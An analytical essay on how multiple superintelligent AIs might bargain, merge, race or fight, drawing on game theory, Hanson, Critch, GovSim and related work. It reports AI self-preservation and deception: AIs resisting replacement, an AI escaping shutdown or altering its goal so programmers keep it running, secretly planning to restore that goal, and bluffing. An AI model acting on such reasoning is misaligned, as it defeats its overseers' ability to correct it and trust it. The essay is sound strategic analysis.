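AIs can commit themselves in ways that states can't. If blue could read red's program and see that it always keeps its promises, blue wouldn't need a sheriff. But red would have to prove that all its machines are running the program it shows. If red's goal and habits are spread over billions of numbers, blue may be unable to interpret them. Red may also refuse to show its program because doing so would reveal weaknesses that blue could exploit, much as the Japanese would have given away their plan.

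Building a joint successor solves part of this problem. Once both parent AIs have handed over their property and shut down, neither can break a promise. It no longer matters which parent would have grown faster, and the successor can hold any lottery itself before it starts building. But the parents must first agree on how much weight it will give each of their goals, and they can still bluff about their strength while they negotiate.

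One AI also has to hand over its property first, and the other might then keep its own. They could reduce this risk by building the successor where both can watch and giving it 1% of their property at a time. Powell finds that bargains break down when power shifts a long way in one step, so smaller steps might work. Hidden reserves would be harder to deal with. Red might have a secret copy of itself on a distant asteroid, or probes that it launched before the talks and can no longer call back.

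The parents don't need to be certain that the successor will serve both their goals. Let $q$ be the probability that it secretly serves only the other parent's goal. With a 70/30 split, red goes ahead if $0.7(1-q) > 0.56$ and blue if $0.3(1-q) > 0.24$, so both accept a risk below 20%. Both gain more with purple paperclips, so red would accept a risk of up to about 38% and blue up to about 73%.

*AI 2027* describes a merger like this, in which an American AI and a Chinese AI end their rivalry. Dwarkesh Patel discussed the scenario on his podcast with Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of its writers. Such a merger could appeal to governments, which might trust a machine that both sides had inspected more than they would trust each other. But the merger in *AI 2027* is part of a story and isn't evidence that real AIs could check each other's work. The governments would also have to check the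 merged AI themselves or trust the two AIs that designed it.

### Who is strong enough to bargain?

An AI that can win before its rival is ready has little reason to offer it anything. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, which is whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several. In their simplest model, the first AI attacks as soon as it can and the second tries to get a defence ready. If $A$ is the time needed to prepare an attack, $D$ the time needed to prepare a defence, and $L$ the second AI's delay in getting started, the first AI ends up alone when

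$$A < L + D$$

If an attack takes 10 days to prepare and a defence takes 5, a second AI that starts 3 days late will survive, but one that starts 7 days late won't. How long the AIs take to become capable doesn't matter, provided that they take equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which someone is fairly confident that the second AI will start months late, while attacks and defences take days. The probabilities they use for this example imply at least a 92% chance of a single winner.

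Those probabilities are only an illustration, and the model assumes that bargaining can't prevent the conflict, so it can't show that there would be no deal. It does show who would win a war, which helps to determine the terms of a deal. If red were certain to win a war that destroyed 20% of the matter, it would still be better off giving blue 10% and avoiding the war. Blue gets nothing only if red's attack would use up or destroy almost nothing, or if red can't rely on blue to stay peaceful once blue has prepared its defence.

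A group can restrain an AI that none of its members could restrain alone. *Defect or Cooperate* imagines ten AIs of similar strength on the internet, one of which is a paperclip maximiser. If it grabs for everything, it succeeds with probability $F$ and otherwise ends up with nothing. If it cooperates, it gets a tenth of everything with probability $G$, the chance that none of the others makes a successful grab. A linear maximiser cooperates if

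$$0.1\,G \geq F$$

The essay calls the AIs that punish a defector a "posse". It sets $G$ equal to $1 - F$, so the maximiser cooperates only if the posse would beat a defector at least 10 times out of 11 (about 91%). A 90% win rate is just too low to deter the maximiser, but 99% is easily enough. If all nine of the other AIs might also defect, each with the same chance of success, the posse has to win about 94% of the time. With 1,000 AIs instead of ten, each would have a much smaller share to lose, so under the essay's assumption the posse would have to win 99.9% of the time.

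The essay suggests that the ten AIs could cooperate until they escape Earth and then head for different stars. This is a value handshake in which the AIs divide territory, and it lasts only as long as they gain nothing by chasing each other. A maximiser that expected to lose a fight might also accept a change to its goal, such as a ban on harming people, if it still expected to make plenty of paperclips.

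### Too many acceptable deals

Red and blue would both prefer any split that gives red between 0.56 and 0.76 to war, but red would like to get 0.75 and blue would like red to get 0.57. If red commits itself to taking no less than 0.75 and blue commits itself to giving red no more than 0.60, they will fight even though both know that many better deals exist.

Greater intelligence may not help AIs with different goals agree on what to build. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that cooperation is a process in which several agents, each reacting to the others, settle on a good stable arrangement out of many possible ones, rather than a skill that an AI acquires as it becomes more capable. The paper objects that developers mostly train AIs on a "solipsistic" model of the world, using fixed data and tests that never react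 to what the AI does. When an AI exploits a pattern in other agents' behaviour, it gives them a reason to change that behaviour, and the pattern disappears faster the harder the AI exploits it.

They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Rival booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand looks high. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, even though every system has done its job perfectly.

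This is a good reason to doubt that clever AIs will cooperate automatically, but a weaker reason to expect them to fail. Trivedi and colleagues also cite pricing programs that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating, which worked for all the programs but hurt customers. Red and blue could likewise settle on 70/30 simply because it matches the odds of war. But each would have to realise that the other was adapting to it, and a superintelligence that had only faced fixed tests might learn this too late.

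### Threats and bans

An AI can get a larger share by making war worse for the other side. Suppose blue rigs the territory with explosive charges, so that a war would destroy 60% of the matter instead of 20%. War is then worth only $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$ to red, which might accept a share of 0.30 instead of 0.70. Red may suspect a bluff, because war would also be worse for blue, at 0.12. Blue could make the threat believable by removing its own ability to switch off the charges. But red might already have built itself never to give in to threats, in which case the charges would go off.

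*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers trade between people with different moral views. The two had argued in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and this one examines whether people might reach such a future anyway. Its summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, warns that if some groups carry out threats, the future could lose much of its value or even end up worse than nothing. For an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips, the worst possible outcome is a universe without any. An AI that also hated staples would be open to far worse threats, because a rival could threaten to fill a galaxy with staples unless the AI met its demands.

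Two other obstacles in the summary also apply to AIs. If one party has nearly all the power, it may not need to trade with anyone. A majority can also ban what a minority wants most. MDMA is illegal in most rich countries, although someone who cares only about pleasure might consider it one of the best things money can buy. A league of AIs could likewise ban purple paperclips, even if the few members that wanted them would have given up a lot of metal for some.

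### One builder again

If the AIs merge, they become a single system with a more complicated final goal. That system has as much reason as any paperclip maximiser to want all the matter within reach, and an outside observer might not be able to tell whether it began as one AI or many. AIs that divide the territory instead act like a singleton only if their treaty is well enforced and covers more than the border.

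What they build depends on the deal. A treaty that divides the territory produces a patchwork of red and blue regions. A successor might also produce a patchwork if it has quotas to fill or if different materials suit different products. Where the goals overlap, it might build something that neither parent would have chosen alone. A successor that follows a plain average of its parents' goals could fill the universe with one parent's favourite product.

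AIs that start on the same planet should agree on what to build before they launch any probes, because most of the reachable galaxies are too far away for a reply to get back. AIs that start in different galaxies can't do this, and may not meet until each has filled a large region with paperclips of its own colour. They may still be able to compromise then. If red paperclips make up 70% of the total and blue ones 30%, both AIs would gain by turning every paperclip purple, as long as the work used up less than about 22% of the metal.

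## Would competition convert the universe without any agreement?

AIs that never reach a settlement might still convert everything within reach, but each might end up with less than it could have had. Suppose the red and blue paperclip makers are spreading through the same galaxy, and whichever reaches a star first keeps it. Each can travel slowly or race. Racing uses far more matter, because the fuel a probe needs for braking rises exponentially with its speed. Say slow expansion burns 1% of the galaxy and racing burns 40%. If both AIs do the same thing, they split what is left. If only one races, it reaches every star first.

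| Red's share of the galaxy | Blue travels slowly | Blue races |
|---|---|---|
| Red travels slowly | 49.5% | 0% |
| Red races | 60% | 30% |

Each AI gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each ends up with 30% when it could have had 49.5%. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, in which people use up a shared resource because each of them bears only part of the loss. But if racing burned 60% of the galaxy, a lone racer would get only 40%, and each AI would prefer to travel slowly as long as it expected the other to do so.

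### What the frontier selects for

Hanson (1998) worked out how far such a race could go in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. His colonists live at "oases", such as stars, and send out "seeds" that start new colonies. He assumed that colonists vary in what they want, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce ownership of a star that nobody has reached. Eventually, the colonists at the front are those travelling at the highest average speed a lineage can sustain, because everyone slower has fallen behind.

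The number of new colonies that each colony founds at the front is

$$G = \frac{R}{C \times A}$$

where $R$ is what the colony has to spend when it launches, $C$ is the cost of a seed, and $A$ is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive. Suppose a colony can afford 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so that $G$ is 2. It could then launch earlier with fewer seeds, or send faster seeds that fail more often, and its descendants would still replace themselves while pulling ahead of everyone else. Some lineage will do this, and the pressure continues until $G$ falls to 1. At a stable front, each colony therefore puts all it has into seeds, and on average one of them founds a new colony.

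Such colonists would devote enormous resources to shielding. If one unshielded seed in a trillion survives the journey, a shield that halves the danger per light year would let one in a million survive, so it would be worth using up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

Competing colonists could also ruin a galaxy for everyone without tiling it. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, compares the colonisation front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. A colony grows until its growth starts to slow, then launches its seeds, and any stragglers hurry after them instead of starting slow mining projects. Most oases far behind the front would then hold only wrecked seeds and empty colonies, with the best resources gone and vast amounts of other matter untouched.

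Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He assumes, for example, that no seed can reliably travel a million light years in one trip, so colonists spread in short hops and selection acts over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for direct long-range flights, which would take only two or three generations. It adds that their plan isn't designed for speed, so competing colonists might choose a different one.

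Selection also needs colonists who differ. Copies of one paperclip maximiser that all kept its goal would have nobody to race, and they would travel at whatever speed produced the most paperclips. Hanson accepts that a strong central government could limit the pace of expansion if it kept all colonists similar for a million years. But he thinks once enough different colonists have left at high speed, nobody behind them can threaten or reward them.

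### Ten per cent for paperclips

During a race, paperclips are a luxury. Suppose one lineage puts all its output into growth, while another spends 10% of its output on paperclips and so grows 0.9 times as fast. By the time the first has doubled 100 times, the second has doubled 90 times, and the first is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{90}} = 2^{10} = 1024$$

If the paperclip makers and their rivals started out equal, the paperclip makers now have less than 0.1% of the total. If they had spent only 1% on paperclips, they would be half the size of their rivals.

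Bostrom applied similar reasoning to minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a population of software minds that can copy themselves. Some spend part of their time on things that make life worth living, such as humour, games and love, while others only work and multiply. If the second kind multiply faster, they could eventually crowd out the first. Even consciousness might disappear if it turned out to be an inefficient way of getting work done. He presented this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and thought only a singleton could reliably prevent it.

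A hundred doublings are more than the reachable universe has room for, since a lineage that started with one star would fill it in about 71. The growth also can't stay exponential. A colony deep inside the settled region has no empty stars nearby, and new territory is available only at the edge, which moves outward no faster than light. If the edge moves at speed $v$, the settled volume after time $t$ is

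$$V = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi (vt)^3$$

A lineage whose edge moves at 90% of its rival's speed has $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of its rival's volume, however long the race lasts.

Diverting 10% of output to paperclips may slow the edge by much less than 10%, because it lengthens only the stops. Suppose probes fly at half the speed of light and each stop takes 500 years, the time Freitas's replicator needs to copy itself. This diversion stretches each stop to about 556 years.

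| Length of each hop | Speed of the paperclip lineage's edge, compared with its rival's | Volume compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 90.3% | 74% |
| 1,000 light years | 97.8% | 94% |
| 1 million light years | 99.997% | 99.99% |

These figures assume that each lineage expands into its own part of the sky. If they share the same sky, faster probes can overtake slower ones, since space is nearly empty. Suppose two lineages set out at the same moment from stars 10 light years apart, and one is slower by a fraction $\varepsilon$. Ignoring cosmic expansion, the slower one can't be first to any star more than about $10/\varepsilon$ light years from home. Even with the longest hops in the table, this limit is only about 360,000 light years, enough to cover the Milky Way and a few small neighbours. To stay ahead out to 16.5 billion light years in even one direction, the paperclip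 lineage would have to match its rival's speed to within about one part in 1.65 billion.

So the cubic limit protects a slower lineage only if its rival leaves it some territory. A maximiser that has to share a frontier should make no paperclips there.

### Expand first, build later

A patient maximiser can copy the strategy of the fastest expander, wait until no unclaimed galaxies remain within reach, and then turn its factories over to paperclips. Its probes differ from the rival's only in carrying instructions for what to do afterwards. A probe already needs a mind, star maps and a complete library of technology, so those instructions might take up a billionth of its memory. If the extra mass slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be 0.01 light years behind after travelling 10 billion light years, and luck with dust or the spacing of stars would matter far more.

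If empty galaxies went on forever, a speed advantage of even one part in a trillion would eventually give the faster lineage the whole frontier. By the same rule as before, though, the slower lineage would lose its last frontier only after about $10^{13}$ light years, which is hundreds of times further than any probe can get in an expanding universe.

A maximiser would lose less by waiting than it might seem, because most colonies soon have little to contribute to the race. In a settled sphere with a radius of a billion light years and hops of 1,000 light years, only about three colonies in a million are within one hop of the edge. The others could beam power or research results outward, but this help becomes less valuable as fewer galaxies remain unclaimed. A maximiser could therefore start making paperclips in the middle of its territory while the edge was still expanding at full speed.

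This strategy wouldn't suit a maximiser that prefers this year's paperclips to next year's, but the race to colonise selects against such impatience. Hanson finds that colonists in a steadily moving wave have unlimited patience for any investment whose returns keep up with the wave.

### Firms with nobody in charge

Competition could also crowd people out on Earth, before anyone launches a probe. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in 2021, describes a future "production web" of automated companies. It begins when technology firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with each other faster and faster until they no longer need anything from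 companies outside the web. The automated firms' human workers retire on generous terms.

For a while, people get a flood of cheap goods. This makes it hard to sue the companies, because American competition law is mostly concerned with whether consumers are worse off. The directors can't tell whether their firms are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are also too well defended to shut down. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

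Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks and governments try to keep up, but countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. All three end the same way because the pressure to produce more is the same in each. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant, who still get there even if the leader changes or someone wanders off and comes back. Fixing or shutting down a single company would accomplish little, since another would take its place. He recommends giving AIs strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure.

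Competition alone would not produce this ending, however. A company whose AI really served its shareholders would have no reason to use up the air they breathe, unless it expected other companies to do so anyway. Suppose there are ten companies, and each earns 1 by burning a unit of oxygen, which costs each of the ten 0.2. A company that burns a unit gains 0.8 overall, so every company does it, and each ends up with $1 - 10 \times 0.2 = -1$. All ten would sign an enforceable ban. The story therefore requires that the companies fail to make such a deal or that the AIs have stopped caring about people. The AIs have partly stopped caring in the story, because the companies' real goals are opaque networks of parameters that training shaped in the early days of the software boom.

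### Could rivals hold a maximiser back?

Other agents might instead stop a maximiser from taking too much. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) argues that paperclip disasters are a kind of tragedy of the commons, and that a market could prevent them by making each agent pay for the harm it does.

Their mechanism is a type of auction named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Every agent reports how much it values each possible plan, and the mechanism chooses the plan $a^*$ with the highest total. Agent $i$ then pays

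$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*)$$

where $v_j$ is the value that agent $j$ puts on a plan. The first sum is how well the other agents could have done without agent $i$, and the second is how well they actually do.

Suppose a paperclip AI values the ore under a forest at 50, while a timber company values the forest at 40 and some villagers value it at 30. The forest stays, because 70 is more than 50. If the AI valued the ore at 90, it would get the ore but would have to pay 70. Lying doesn't help, since an AI that valued the ore at 50 but claimed 90 would also pay 70, and so lose 20. In the standard version of this arrangement, the company and the villagers receive none of the 70. When they save the forest, as in the first case, the villagers pay 10 and the company pays 20, because each of them changed the result at the AI's expense.

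The paper also gives an example of two oil refineries. If neither pays for its greenhouse gases, they emit about 303,000 tons a day between them. At a price of $190 a ton, one cuts production by roughly 40% and the other by roughly 50%, and their combined emissions fall to about 29,000 tons a day.

Ng and colleagues expect the other agents in such a market to eventually outbid a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser's reward for each extra paperclip shrinks, while the other agents offer more to stop it as the damage grows. Paperclip production ends when their combined offers exceed the maximiser's.

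A maximiser with a linear goal doesn't fit the first of these expectations, so only the other agents' offers could stop it, and only if it had to accept the auction's result. Suppose it could seize the ore by force but would lose a fifth of the ore's value in doing so. If it values the ore at 90, it would gain 72 by force and 20 through the auction. If it values the ore at 50, it would gain 40 by force and nothing through the auction. In both cases it would ignore the auction unless the others could punish it.

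Ng and colleagues assume in their argument that the agents have roughly equal power, and they warn that this could change over time as stronger agents gain more power. If a single superintelligence dominates the rest, paperclip production stops only when it chooses. The mechanism is therefore a way to run an enforceable bargain, which competing agents by definition don't have.

Even when rivals compete on equal terms, they may not care what happens to people. Suppose the villagers can't take part and the timber company has gone out of business. The only other bidder is an AI that makes staples and values the ore at 60. It outbids the paperclip AI, so a rival has restrained the maximiser, but the forest is still destroyed. The total counts only the agents that take part. People would be safe if they could take part and had enough to pay with, but that is what they lose in the production web.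 Ng and colleagues offer their market as an addition to building AIs with good goals, and suggest that several such controls might be enough together even if none is enough alone.

### Five fishermen and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim to test whether AI systems can share a resource without anyone to enforce the rules. In one of its three scenarios, five agents running the same language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, unless fewer than 5 tons are left, in which case they never recover. The other scenarios replace the fish with pasture or clean river water but work the same way.

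If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers fully every time, and each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons. The researchers ran each model 15 times, five times in each scenario, and counted a run as a success if the resource lasted 12 months.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
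|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never got through a year. Piatti and colleagues blame poor foresight. Clever selfishness doesn't explain the failures, since even an agent that cared only about its own catch would want the lake to last. Models did significantly better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Talking to each other also cut overuse by 21%, and most of the talk was negotiation.

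In the experiment closest to a paperclip maximiser, researchers added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already spent three months together, and told the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In one successful run, the newcomer took a great deal at first, and the others then talked it into taking less. They had no way to punish it, so a more stubborn newcomer could have kept taking as much.

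*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) used the same design and again suggests that agents may fail because they can't predict the long-term effects of what they take. If so, the failures in the table are weak evidence about newer models, which plan much further ahead than those of 2024. Better planning would remove this cause of collapse but not the incentive to race in the red and blue example, where both AIs foresee the result perfectly. The simulated lake also refills, unlike a galaxy's fuel, and its fishers can compare catches every month, which colonists thousands of light years apart couldn't do.

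Nor does cooperation among AIs protect anyone outside the group, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### After the fire

The colonists who stay behind determine what fills a region long after the front has passed. According to Hanson, selection works only weakly against leaving a few colonists at an oasis once its seeds have gone, and those few could later resettle the empty stars nearby. Suppose two lineages each pass through half the stars in a galaxy. One leaves a paperclip factory at one star in 1,000, and the other leaves a staple factory at one star in 10,000. If the factories then spread equally fast, about 91% of the galaxy ends up with paperclips, even though the two lineages did equally well in the race.

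The factories would be safe only if defence takes fewer resources than attack. Hanson thinks it does, because an invader has to bring everything across interstellar space, but he allows that weapons which destroy an oasis from a distance might be within an attacker's means. In that case the race would continue after the empty stars ran out. Each owner would have to keep turning metal into weapons, shields and hiding places, and could make paperclips only from what was left.

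A patient maximiser could also lose its goal, because winning the race does nothing to preserve it. A probe that lost its instructions for making paperclips would travel just as fast, or very slightly faster, and so would its descendants. Animals that live in dark caves often lose their sight over many generations for a similar reason, because blindness is no disadvantage there. The maximiser would have to rely entirely on checksums and sealed originals to keep the goal intact. Lineages that never had such a goal, or didn't protect it, would go on building probes, fuel plants and launchers because their ancestors did.

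Competition without agreement is therefore more likely to fill the universe with machinery for growth than with paperclips. Large numbers of paperclips would appear only where a maximiser had expanded as fast as its fastest rivals for billions of years, kept its program unchanged, and could safely stop defending itself for long enough to turn the metal into paperclips.

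## What is left of instrumental convergence when there are many agents?

A lone paperclip maximiser would try to survive, keep its final goal, improve itself and gain resources, because each of these would help it make more paperclips. Other agents complicate this reasoning, because they might carry on its work after it is gone, offer it a deal or attack it for its metal. Tarsney treats most of these four goals as ways of gaining power, but the presence of other agents affects each goal differently.

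| Goal | Single system | Copies | Agents under agreement | Competing agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | protects itself, because nobody else will make its paperclips | protect the goal and enough copies to carry it on | protect themselves, but may hand over to a joint successor | protect themselves heavily and may strike first |
| Keeping its final goal | almost always | almost always, and copies check one another | may give up part of it in a bargain | may change it to win allies or deter attackers |
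| Self-improvement | yes, after waiting until it is safe | yes, and one copy's discovery serves them all | yes, but a partner may demand limits, since a sudden gain in strength can break the deal | yes, and sooner, at greater risk of losing the goal |
| Resources | takes everything it can reach | take everything, and don't mind which copy holds it | take an agreed share and trade | seize what they can, even if the race wastes much of it |

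The table describes agents that do whatever serves their goals, and Thorstad doubts that real systems will be like this.

Survival is the instrumental goal whose importance differs most between a single system and one of many copies. Suppose a meteoroid is heading for one of a thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser. A shield would use metal worth 5,000 paperclips, and a replacement copy would use metal worth 2,000. The copy should let the meteoroid hit it, because replacing it would use less metal. A single system would build the shield, because nothing would be left to build a replacement.

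The copy is indifferent to its own death only if it trusts the others. If it expects to make a million paperclips in its lifetime, and thinks there is a 1% chance that its replacement will have a different goal, its death would mean another 10,000 paperclips lost on average, so the shield is worth building. Copies that couldn't check one another's goals might all start to hoard metal for their own protection, and could end up fighting over it even though they all still wanted the same thing.

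### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Turner measured the power of an agent with no rivals as roughly what it could expect to achieve, averaged over the goals it might have. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, which Stavrianos wrote in 2021 with Turner as his mentor, extends this measure to several agents. In a team project, for example, you can get almost any result you want if your teammates do whatever you ask, but very little if they sabotage you. Your power therefore depends on their behaviour as well as yours.

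To make this precise, Stavrianos uses Bayesian games. Each player $i$ receives a type $t_i$, which can determine its goal, and everybody knows how likely each combination of types is. The players then act at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. A strategy $\sigma_i$ gives player $i$'s action for each type it might have, and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's strategies. If $r_i$ is the player's reward and $a_i$ its action, then

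$$\text{Power}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_i \mid t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i}\big]\Big]$$

In words, hold the other players' strategies fixed, find player $i$'s best reply for each type, and average the results.

His theorem covers games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$, so that one can gain only what another loses. In such a game

$$\sum_i \text{Power}_i(\sigma) \geq c$$

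and the two sides are equal exactly when every player is already making its best reply to the others, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose red and blue each hold 50 of 100 stars and guard 20 of them badly. Against the other's present strategy, each could get 70 stars, so their power adds up to 140. If red guards its weak stars, blue can get only 50, while red can still get 70, and the total falls to 120. If blue then does the same, the total falls to 100. Neither gained any power by guarding its stars, but each reduced the other's. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at using their opportunities.

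A reader of his post objected that this was obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that he had first expected the total to be constant however well or badly the agents played. The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes total opposition. It describes what happens to power when agents are already fighting over a fixed amount, so it doesn't establish whether agents with different goals will fight.

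For agents with identical goals, Stavrianos suspects that each has as much power as it would with perfectly obedient teammates. This claim needs an extra condition, because even copies of the same agent can fail to coordinate. If two copies must build a factory together, and each expects the other to go to a poor site, neither gains by going to a better site alone.

Turner has since added a warning to Stavrianos's post that it treats a reward function as the agent's goal, when in training, reward changes an AI's behaviour without necessarily becoming what the AI wants. The mathematics still applies to an imagined maximiser whose goal we specify.

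### Conflict on a three-by-three grid

In 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, used simulations to test whether agents come into conflict when their goals are merely unrelated, with help from Simon Suo. Two agents, one representing a person and the other a powerful AI, move around a grid of nine squares. Each gets a reward that depends on where both of them are, so there are $9 \times 9 = 81$ possible situations. Harris drew the rewards for every situation at random, between 0 and 1.

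The person learns first, while the AI moves at random. Harris then freezes the person's behaviour and lets the AI learn the best response to it. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour is effectively fixed. He repeats this for many draws of the rewards and uses a version of Turner's formula to calculate how much power each agent has in each situation. The correlation between the two agents' power shows whether situations that are good for one also tend to be good for the other. It runs from 1, for complete agreement, to −1, for complete opposition.

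When both agents always have the same rewards, the correlation is 1. The person has slightly more power when the AI is in the centre and the person is in a corner (0.921) than when they swap places (0.914), because the AI makes better use of the centre for both of them. When the rewards are independent, the correlation falls to about −0.5. The person then does better if the AI has fewer places to go, even though neither agent's rewards were drawn to oppose the other's. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

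He also mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between their power stayed negative until that probability reached about 20%. The figure depends on how he mixed the cases, so it isn't an estimate of how much people and AIs would need to share values.

A larger maze of 31 squares gave similar results. At first the agents could pass through each other. When Harris forbade them to occupy the same square, conflict fell between agents that planned only a short way ahead, because both did better by keeping apart, but rose between agents that planned further ahead, because the AI could trap the person in a dead end.

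Agents with unrelated goals conflict here even when they can pass through each other and there is nothing to take. This is because each agent's rewards depend on where the other one stands, so both have strong preferences about the same situations. When the AI moves, the person faces a completely different set of rewards. If each agent cared only about its own square, neither could affect the other in the version without blocking, and the correlation would be zero.

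Real agents with unrelated goals could still need the same resources. Paperclips and staples, for example, both take steel. Two agents might also cooperate on most things but compete over one scarce material, like two friends in a building game who both want the same block of gold. Harris presents his results as existence proofs and says he has not studied the question systematically. The simulated person also can't adapt to the AI, so the simulations are better evidence about an AI dominating people than about AIs of equal strength.

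### Changing one's own goal

A lone maximiser keeps its goal because it judges any change to that goal by how many paperclips would result. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that the same test can favour a change when other agents are watching. For this to happen, the AI must usually expect to do better by its old goal after the change, care how other agents treat it, and have a goal that they can at least partly see.

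Suppose a paperclip AI expects its programmers to switch it off. With its present goal, it has a 10% chance of escaping and turning all matter into paperclips, so its expected share is 10%. If it adopts a goal that reserves 70% of the matter for people and the rest for paperclips, and lets the programmers verify this, there is a 90% chance they will leave it running. Its expected share for paperclips is then $0.9 \times 0.3 = 27\%$. A promise wouldn't work, because the AI would break it once it could no longer be switched off.

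Demski and colleagues showed that some agents never gain by rewriting themselves. Their result assumes that only an agent's outward behaviour matters, so it doesn't apply here, where the programmers can read the AI's goal. If the programmers could instead read and trust the AI's instructions for its future behaviour, the AI might be able to keep its goal and commit itself to a rule.

More honesty isn't always an advantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids the fields if it can't tell. Suppose the AI loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness, and the AI loses $0.5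 \times 100 = 50$ on average. If everyone knows the AI might lie, the attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong, so it raids the fields and the AI loses only 10.

Some possible changes are stranger. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips so that its enemies might make lots of them to spite it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

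Several goal changes in a row can be disastrous for an AI's original goal, even if each change looks worthwhile by the goal it has at the time. Suppose a maximiser working alone would turn 30% of the matter into paperclips. It allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and to prove their good faith they both adopt a goal that counts paperclips and thumbtacks at half weight. They expect to use 40% of the matter for each, which scores $0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 40 = 40$. Then they meet a third AI, whose goal is to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips. War would leave them with 20% for each product, a score of 20. Adopting the third AI's goal would put 90% of the matter into thumbtacks, which scores 45 on their present goal. They agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now tries to eliminate paperclips.

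To prevent this, the AI should have made the first change on the condition that it would never change its goal again unless the change also served its original goal. It could also secretly install a program to restore the old goal later. But its allies would suspect this, and once the AI had the new goal, it would search for the program too, because it would no longer want its old goal back.

Competition can push the process to an extreme. Miller and colleagues describe AIs that compete for resources they need to survive, have the same technology, die if they fall slightly behind, and don't agree to limit the competition. An AI that gives 51% of its concern to treating allies well is a more attractive partner than one that gives 50%, so a third goes to 52%, and so on until almost nothing remains for paperclips. An AI that refuses to compete this way dies and makes no paperclips, so even a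 paperclip maximiser would accept the tiny share that remains.

In that setting, final goals converge as well as instrumental ones. But the four conditions are hard to meet, and an AI that reached most of its galaxies before anyone else would seldom meet them. Miller and colleagues present their argument as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, but they accept its weaker form, that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in some environment. Their cases count more against the claim that agents will keep their goals.

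### Would they trade or steal?

An AI that needs more metal can buy it or take it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) examine this choice for humans and human-level AIs with conflicting goals. They argue that under present law both sides have more reason to go to war than to trade. A company owns its AI and has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The AI has reason to resist, and the threat of punishment does little to deter it because it already expects to be switched off.

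Their basic model has two players, a united humanity and one AI, and each can attack the other or ignore it. The numbers below are only an illustration. Humanity's score comes first in each cell.

| | AI ignores humanity | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity ignores the AI | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| Humanity attacks | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores more by attacking, whether the other side attacks (20 instead of 0) or not (80 instead of 50). So both attack and get 20, although each would have got 50 if neither had attacked.

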